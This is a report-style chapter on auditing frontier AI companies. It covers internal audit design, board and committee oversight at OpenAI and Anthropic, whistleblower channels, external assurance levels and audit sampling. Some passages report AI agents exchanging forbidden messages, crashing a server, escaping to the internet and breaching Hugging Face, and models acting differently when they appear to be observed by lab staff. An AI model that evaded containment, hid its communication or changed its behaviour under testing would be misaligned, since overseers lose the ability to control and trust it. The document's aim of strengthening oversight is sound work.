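Someone also needs to check that the people who approve releases follow their own procedure. Inside an organisation, this job falls to internal audit, the third of the three lines, and to the board that receives the auditors' reports.

### Designing an internal audit unit

Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies, but most of the frontier developers that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention it in their safety frameworks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what such a unit might look like. They reason from professional standards and practice in other industries, so their estimates of cost and benefit have not been tested at an AI company.

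The internal audit unit has a head, usually called the chief audit executive, and a written charter that sets out its mandate. The unit reports directly to the board or to the board's audit committee. The board should decide the head's appointment, pay and dismissal, because a chief executive who controlled these could discourage awkward findings. Auditors who come from a safety or engineering team should not audit controls they recently helped to design.

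The unit's work includes governance audits and model audits. Gomez and colleagues add system audits, which check the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, whereas new ways of tricking a model can make a model audit's findings obsolete within weeks. But a company can look well governed on paper and still be unsafe. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

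#### Access

Internal auditors are supposed to see everything their work requires. Policies and organisation charts let them describe what the company intends, but they need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out what people do. Some model-level work requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without any safeguards. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a sealed environment, for a limited time and under monitoring. If it still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the refusal affected their conclusions.

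#### Staff

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company and work inside its security | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Contracted out | Quick to set up, with experienced auditors | Sensitive data leaves the company, and the firm may also sell it consulting |
| Mixed | Specialists join for particular audits | People may be unsure who owns a finding |

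Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This seems the best choice for most developers, since few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, contracted out its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed model and had a largely in-house team by 2024. A hospital probably has internal auditors already and could hire an AI specialist for the few days it takes to audit a triage model.

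#### The annual plan

The auditors first rank the organisation's risks, then work out how each could lead to harm and which controls are meant to prevent it. Those controls are candidates for an audit. The sample plan from Gomez and colleagues allocates 100 days to auditing the tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to the filters that block harmful output and 80 to incident response. Together, these three audits would take one person more than a working year.

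Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least annually, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Quarterly reviews are sensible for AI because its risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

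High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between audits. Auditing everything each quarter would exhaust the safety staff, who have to answer the auditors' questions. The paper instead suggests automated checks of fast-changing systems and quick reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability.

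### Auditing one control

Suppose a developer requires every model's safety tests to be complete before the model reaches users. Suppose also that the developer made 60 releases last year, counting updates and trials with outsiders.

The auditor first examines the design of the control, asking whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. The publishing system rejects any model without an approval number, but engineers can bypass this check for urgent fixes. The procedure does not require them to finish the tests afterwards, which is a weakness even if nobody has exploited it.

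Next, the auditor checks whether the control worked in practice by going through the publishing system's log of everything that reached users and looking for the test record behind each release. Starting with the safety team's files could miss releases that skipped the tests, because they might have no file.

Since both systems record dates, it is better to compare all 60 releases automatically than to check a small random sample. If 6 of the 60 went out too early, a sample of 10 would miss all six about 32 per cent of the time, and a sample of 25 about 3 per cent of the time. After the comparison, the auditor can read a few files closely to see whether the tests covered the version that users received and whether anyone dropped a test to finish on time.

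The comparison turns up six early releases, all through the emergency route. Interviews reveal that two fixed urgent security faults and four were ordinary launches running late. The finding might read:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What happened | Six of 60 releases reached users before testing ended; four were not emergencies |
| Cause | Any engineering manager can open the emergency route, and nobody reviews its use |
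| Effect | Users received versions that nobody had fully tested |
| Recommendation | Require the decider's approval; withdraw the release unless testing ends within 72 hours |
| Management's response | Agreed, by 31 March |
| Owner | Head of engineering |

On 31 March the head of engineering reports that the work is done. Before closing the finding, the auditor tries to push a dummy model through the emergency route without approval, then checks every emergency release over the next three months. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finding goes to the audit committee. If management decides to accept the risk, the chief audit executive tells the board, which can overrule management.

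Testing a repair matters because people often fix only the symptom. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts how agents under test at OpenAI crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026. They had been using it to exchange messages they were not supposed to be able to send. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents found another way to communicate, regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An auditor would have asked for evidence that the agents could no longer get out by any route, rather than evidence that the server was working again.

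### What the board needs

A board can decide in advance which releases must come to it, such as those where a model reaches a higher risk tier, an executive overrides a threshold or an evaluator objects in writing. It can't approve every update, and trying to would make it a second management team.

Directors need enough independence to refuse sign-off. Someone who works for the chief executive, or whose own company depends on the developer, will find it hard to refuse. At least one or two directors should understand the tests well enough to notice what is missing from them. The others can contribute experience in security, law or public health, as long as they have staff or outside advisers to help them question the evidence.

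The board should hear from the head of internal audit and the head of safety directly, with no other executives in the room. Otherwise management controls what the directors know. The board also needs the power to delay a release. If it can only dismiss the chief executive, it will hardly ever act, because that step is so drastic. The board committees promised in the White House Accord will need the same access and power to do more than receive reports.

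### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

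One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. The jury sided with Altman over Musk (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the case did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

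Helen Toner, another of the four, said on the TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last complaint is consistent with the episode described in the previous section, when she asked him to prove the GPT-4 approvals.

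#### The review and what changed

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

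This does not refute Toner, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety without objecting to any particular product. Readers also can't tell from the published summary whether the firm checked each of her examples, and OpenAI did not release the full report.

The old board had made serious mistakes of its own. It had no auditor to establish the facts before it acted, and it had not secured the support of staff or investors. Its experience suggests that formal control gives a board little power if employees side with the chief executive and can leave for other jobs.

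OpenAI added three directors and returned Altman to the board. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. He left it that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and confirmed that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

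### OpenAI's committee

The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards and stop a release. When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

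Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter said the committee could "request delays" until certain safeguards were in place, but Fortune (2025) reports that he would not say whether it had ever done so.

Kolter was more forthcoming under oath in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that at other times its requests for more information had delayed a model. He said nobody had resisted.

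The critics doubt that the committee can do this reliably. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". When the critics wrote, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them were in effect overseeing themselves. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers.

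OpenAI has since addressed part of this criticism. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will be only an observer on the company's board, which appears to satisfy a requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

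OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is still unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the Hugging Face breach. If the committee did not know, it had the same problem as the board in 2023, because it could not use its power to stop something it had not heard about.

### Anthropic's board and trust

For oversight, Anthropic relies mainly on who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four current trustees: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard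 physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty.

Just before Anthropic filed to go public, the trust held four of the seven board seats, but its directors could not outvote the others because one of its seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the seats as of early October. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors and stockholders had chosen the other three, with the chief executive breaking ties.

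#### The founders' votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the structure planned for after the share sale. The trust will still elect most of the board. The seven founders will hold a single share, through a company they own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Public stockholders will therefore be unable to outvote the founders on these matters.

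Lichtenberg adds that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at their company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could then amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe against the trustees. Critics saw it as a way for investors to remove a check on themselves, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement is not public.

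Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut spending on safety, but offers much less protection from the founders, who include the chief executive. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, so Anthropic's founders may not find it hard to get employee support.

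#### Comparing the two

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main overseer | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit | Board with a majority chosen by the trust |
| Power over a release | Can require safeguards or a halt | Board and trust must approve some Risk Reports; the board also oversees the chief executive |
| Duty on safety questions | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance stockholders, people affected and the public benefit |
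| Main weakness | Overlapping boards and no known staff | Founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |

OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to stopping a particular model, while Anthropic's is better suited to the slower process of replacing leaders who repeatedly make bad decisions. The trust has become more involved in individual decisions since April 2026, when Anthropic gave it regular briefings and the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz still considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support that description.

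Neither structure replaces an internal audit unit. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which proposed in 2013 that listed companies should have such a unit but later withdrew the proposal. The New York Stock Exchange requires one.

### Reporting channels for staff

Directors often learn of a problem only if an employee tells them. A good reporting channel accepts anonymous reports, bypasses the manager concerned and lets the employee find out what happened next. Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might break its rules. This is useful because people often suspect a problem long before they have enough evidence for a complaint.

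California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

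That rule could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

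Companies can also use contracts to silence people. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements.

Internal auditors can test a reporting channel much like any other control. They can submit a trial report and time the response, and they can check whether people who reported problems in the past two years were more likely than their colleagues to be denied a promotion or leave. A channel that has received no reports deserves suspicion, especially in a company that releases a model every few months.

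### Can a board really stop a release?

Sceptics argue that directors have too little time, knowledge and incentive to stop a release. They are partly right about time, because a director who spends a few days a month on the company can't follow a model through months of tests. But directors of banks and airlines manage the same problem with auditors, staff and rules about what must be reported to them. OpenAI could assign staff to its committee immediately. People with the knowledge are also easier to find than sceptics suggest, since Kolter and Christiano both understand the technology well.

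Incentives are the hardest problem. A delay has an immediate cost, and directors who cause one may upset investors, employees and the chief executive. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also left the board in 2023, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, stockholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business. The state's Supreme Court let such a case proceed in 2019 against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, but insurers paid. These cases give directors a good reason to set up a committee and read its reports, but much less reason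 to refuse a launch, since courts rarely hold directors liable for a bad decision they made on an informed basis.

Kolter's testimony about the two formal requests is the best documented example of a board body holding back a frontier model. He testified under oath, but about his own committee. He described delays, not permanent refusals. Management's lack of resistance could mean either that the committee changed management's mind or that management already wanted what the committee asked for.

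More famous cases are weaker evidence of board oversight. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's pause in November. Directors may have pressed for either decision in private. To find out, an auditor would need the board minutes from before each announcement, including any request for a delay and management's first reply.

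## Planning an external audit

Internal auditors and directors may know a company well, but outsiders have only the company's word for the findings. An external audit should give customers, regulators and the public a better reason to believe them. A company that commissions one, as the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised to do, must first agree with the auditor on the claim to test, the criteria, the scope and the auditor's access. The auditor then does the fieldwork, the developer responds, and the auditor issues an opinion. Publication and follow-up come last.

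It helps to begin with the people who will rely on the audit's result. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, distinguishes five parties. One is responsible for what is being examined, another measures it against the criteria, and another commissions the work. The practitioner, here the auditor, gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. An AI developer often builds the system, measures it and commissions the audit. If the intended users are hospitals that may buy a chatbot, the developer should set the audit's scope only after finding out what the hospitals need to know.

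### A claim that an auditor can test

An auditor would struggle to check a developer's claim that its chatbot is "rigorously tested", because no finding would clearly prove it false. If the developer instead claimed that in 2026 a qualified reviewer saw completed test results and approved every change to the chatbot's safety filters before the change reached users, a single unapproved change would disprove the claim.

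The criteria define the audit's terms. For example, "qualified" might mean that the reviewer had completed the company's training and had not written the change. The auditor and the developer should agree on these definitions before anyone examines the files, for the same reason that the hospital should set its limit on missed heart attacks before testing the alarm.

Checking a company against its own promises achieves little if the promises are weak, as in the Illinois example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors also apply laws, industry standards and good practice, but acknowledges that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. NAAIMES (2026), an international network whose members include Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, has published a step-by-step guide to help outside evaluators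 measure what a model can do, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What a certificate covers

A developer can also choose an existing standard, which saves time and makes companies easier to compare. The main standards cover quite different things.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | What a good result attests | What it does not attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | The organisation has the required policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews | That any particular model is safe |
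| ISO/IEC 42006 | A firm that certifies others to ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier has suitable staff and procedures | Anything about a developer |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over systems and data | The controls were well designed and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a stated period | That a model's answers are accurate or harmless |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | The agent met the requirements when auditors examined it | That later versions do, or that the developer manages its other models well |

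A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it assesses and manages risk in an organised way. The standard sets no minimum score for a model, so a developer could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that issue these certificates, so a buyer should ask whether the developer's certifier meets it.

In a SOC 2 audit, a type of audit developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an accountant might confirm that only authorised employees can alter a chatbot's filters, without testing whether the filters block anything. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

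AIUC-1 comes closest to testing how a product behaves. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a firm that helps companies prepare for certification, describes 51 requirements, an annual audit and technical tests at least every quarter. However, documents alone can satisfy the auditor for some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results.

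In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the company behind AIUC-1, announced a combined service. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review could help a company choose an AI customer service agent, but it would not show a government whether a developer was right to release a frontier model.

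### How scope misleads

A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead readers. HireVue, an American company that sells software for video job interviews, had drawn heavy criticism for analysing applicants' faces. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped doing so and publicised an audit by ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. HireVue said the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

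ORCAA had examined only one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and not the facial analysis that had caused most of the controversy. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and argued that it could not support a general conclusion about the company's products. An employer who saw only the announcement could easily have thought that it could.

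Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may make the same mistake about audits under the White House Accord, which doesn't define who may perform them or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the HireVue case supports the warning. A contract can reduce the risk by requiring the developer to state the scope and main exclusions wherever it quotes the auditor's conclusion.

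Auditors have more chances to make this kind of error with frontier developers, because these companies run many systems at once. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while employees use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. The company might connect the audited model to the internet a week later. Two systems that are safe separately might be dangerous together, or a company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights open to theft. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors", because the auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from one part. They therefore want auditors to consider a developer's models, computing hardware and governance together, even when an audit focuses on one of them.

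### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | A test interface to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company says |
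| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the models, versions without safeguards, decision records, test logs, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, with continuous monitoring of the company | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
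| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the experts |

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the claim about filter changes would read the approval policy, interview the people in charge and look for obvious gaps. At AAL-2, the auditor would examine approval records and repeat some of the tests. An AAL-3 auditor would watch important approvals as they happened, and an AAL-4 team would also search for changes the company had deliberately hidden.

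An audit's AAL describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. An auditor at AAL-3 could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertises its level without the auditor's findings therefore tells customers very little about safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

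The levels are a useful vocabulary, but so far only a proposal. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from greater demand for audits. The paper recommends measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does, two reports at AAL-2 may be less comparable than readers would expect from the shared label.

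### What each form of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answered these questions during the test | What other versions do, and what the model could do without its filters |
| Deeper model access | What the model can do if safeguards fail, and whether it may be hiding an ability | Whether the company uses the model as described |
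| Documents | What the company decided and told staff to do | Whether staff did it |
| Interviews | How people work, and whether they feel able to object | What they forgot or chose not to mention |
| Logs | What the systems recorded, and when | Anything that no system recorded or that someone deleted |

Deeper access matters because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. If the public chatbot declines to explain how to attack a power station, the auditor learns something about its filters but little about its knowledge. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone might get out of the model if they stole it or got around its safeguards. Auditors may also want to read the model's intermediate reasoning, inspect its internal activity or train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

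Policies, logs and interviews are most useful together. Suppose the approval policy gives reviewers a full day to examine each filter change, but the logs show one reviewer approving 40 in an hour. An interview might reveal that the changes were identical copies for different countries, or that a manager had told the reviewer to clear the backlog before a launch.

Auditors mainly need access to people, Maurice Chiodo says in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors overwhelmed by a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, so that someone can examine each role. A team can plan its interviews with the toolkit from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026),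 which includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage and questions for each person.

Deep access requires the same precautions against leaks as in an internal audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest separate teams for the most sensitive material. Companies can use such precautions as an excuse to obstruct the audit. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

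### Is the audited model the deployed one?

Even a thorough audit can test a different model from the one customers use. Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI evaluation centre in 2023, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that two models sold under the same name on different days may not be the same, and that outsiders cannot tell.

The simplest way to check that the audited copy matches the public service is to send both the same questions, using ordinary customer accounts for the public service. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor compares patterns across many answers. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of statistical signature in AAL-2. The comparison should expose a completely different model, but might miss a small alteration or a version that only some customers receive. The auditor should therefore use accounts in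 several countries, on different subscriptions and at different times.

Tang proposes stronger evidence. The developer would publish a hash of each deployed version, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It would also run the model so that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, so others could replay a test. The safety tests would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that produces signed evidence of what ran there. An independent party would hold a copy of the model and release it on an agreed schedule, for example once public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the old hash and test records.

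A hash of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the model's filters, standing instructions or tools, so the developer would need to include those in the record. The delayed release is also more useful to a court or a historian than to a hospital choosing a supplier this month.

### Fieldwork

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier developers, describes several ways to check a company's safety tests. Auditors can repeat the tests, which may uncover programming errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. They can also review a test's design and ask, for instance, whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge, though this won't catch errors that appear only when the test is run. Finally, they can trace the company's whole argument from its results to its decision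 to release the model.

All three methods start from the developer's own work. Auditors should also run their own tests and try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, since the developer may have overlooked a danger. The Forum separately describes outside specialists who only add expertise or capacity to a company's testing. Their work is useful, but a developer shouldn't present it as an audit of its claims.

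One run of a test is rarely enough. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request once, the auditor should repeat the request many times and report how often the chatbot refuses.

#### Sampling the approvals

Suppose the developer changed the chatbot's filters 1,200 times in 2026. Software can compare the approval and release dates of every change, but a person has to judge whether each reviewer had adequate test results. The auditor draws 59 changes at random from the release log, reads their files and finds nothing wrong.

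If 5 per cent of all approvals were defective, the chance of drawing 59 sound ones would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the approvals are defective. A sample of 58 would give slightly less than 95 per cent confidence.

Now suppose that one of the 59 is defective. The auditor can then say only that the rate is below about 8 per cent. To support the 5 per cent limit with one exception, the sample has to grow to 93:

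0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05

The first term is the chance of finding no defective approvals, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The calculation assumes that the auditor decided in advance to check 93 files and allow one exception, just as the hospital had to fix its number of test cases. If the auditor adds 34 files only after finding an exception in the first 59, a developer with 5 per cent defective approvals passes about 7.5 per cent of the time, so the confidence is only about 92.5 per cent.

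The auditor should also find out what went wrong in the defective file. A missing date and a forged signature each count as one exception in the formula, but a forgery casts doubt on the other files too.

#### Why a clean sample says little about catastrophe

Five per cent of 1,200 is 60, so a clean sample of 59 is compatible with dozens of defective approvals. If only one approval was defective, but it switched off the filter against biological weapons, a random sample of 59 would miss it about 95 per cent of the time, and a sample of 93 about 92 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to read 1,140 of the 1,200 files to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

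Even 1,200 perfect approvals would show only that reviewers followed the procedure, and the filters might still fail. To say with 95 per cent confidence that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the auditor would need about 300,000 random attempts without a failure, and that result might not hold for attackers, whose attempts are not random.

Random sampling works well for estimating how often staff break a routine rule, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster. The auditor should read every approval that affects the most dangerous subjects, examine incidents and near misses, and have specialists attack the filters. The auditor can then sample the remaining changes at random.

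### When the model notices the auditor

A model may also behave differently during a test. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the request appeared to come from an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but they could affect an audit because an auditor looks much more like a lab employee than like an ordinary customer.

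Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a weaker check than it used to be.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. They could review real conversations, with privacy protections for users, or disguise their tests as ordinary work. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are reasonable, so an auditor should compare the model's behaviour in real use and in deliberate tests, and investigate any large difference. Access to the model's internal activity may also help, although Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

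Secret test questions address a related danger, that the developer has trained the model on the test. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. This was progress, because the earlier PySyft trials reported by Brundage and colleagues used only small systems that were not in commercial use. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and hiding the questions from Google does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

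### The response and the opinion

The auditor should send the developer a draft of the report, since even careful auditors misunderstand things. The developer can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence but shouldn't be able to rewrite the conclusions. A record of the developer's objections and the auditor's replies lets readers see what changed between the draft and the final report.

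Financial auditors use four kinds of opinion, which would suit the claim about filter changes:

- **Unqualified:** the claim is true in all important respects.
- **Qualified:** the claim is true except for a stated problem, such as emergency changes that nobody reviewed in time.
- **Adverse:** the claim is materially false.
- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge.

Customers should take a disclaimer seriously if the auditor issued it because the developer withheld evidence. The auditor should state the level of assurance, what the audit excluded and why, the reasoning behind the conclusion, and any recommended fixes.

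### Publication

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Some details need to stay private. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly but withhold material such as dangerous biological data or new ways around a model's safeguards.

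Redactions can also protect a company from embarrassment. Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question".

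Chiodo's position goes too far, because a full account of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. But the developer shouldn't decide alone what to redact. The contract could require the developer to give a reason for every redaction, send disputes to an arbitrator, and let the auditor say publicly if the published version is misleading. It should also protect the auditor's payment and future access after an unfavourable report.

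### Follow-up and expiry

The auditor should return to test the promised repairs, much as an internal auditor does before closing a finding. The chatbot will keep changing, which is a harder problem. If the developer changes its filters 1,200 times a year, or more than three times a day, a report that takes a month to write may describe settings no longer in use.

Brundage and colleagues propose much the same mix of periodic reviews, extra reviews after major events and automated checks that Gomez and colleagues recommend for internal audit. They would also let certificates lapse. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers, and the auditor would downgrade or suspend it if any of these changed materially.

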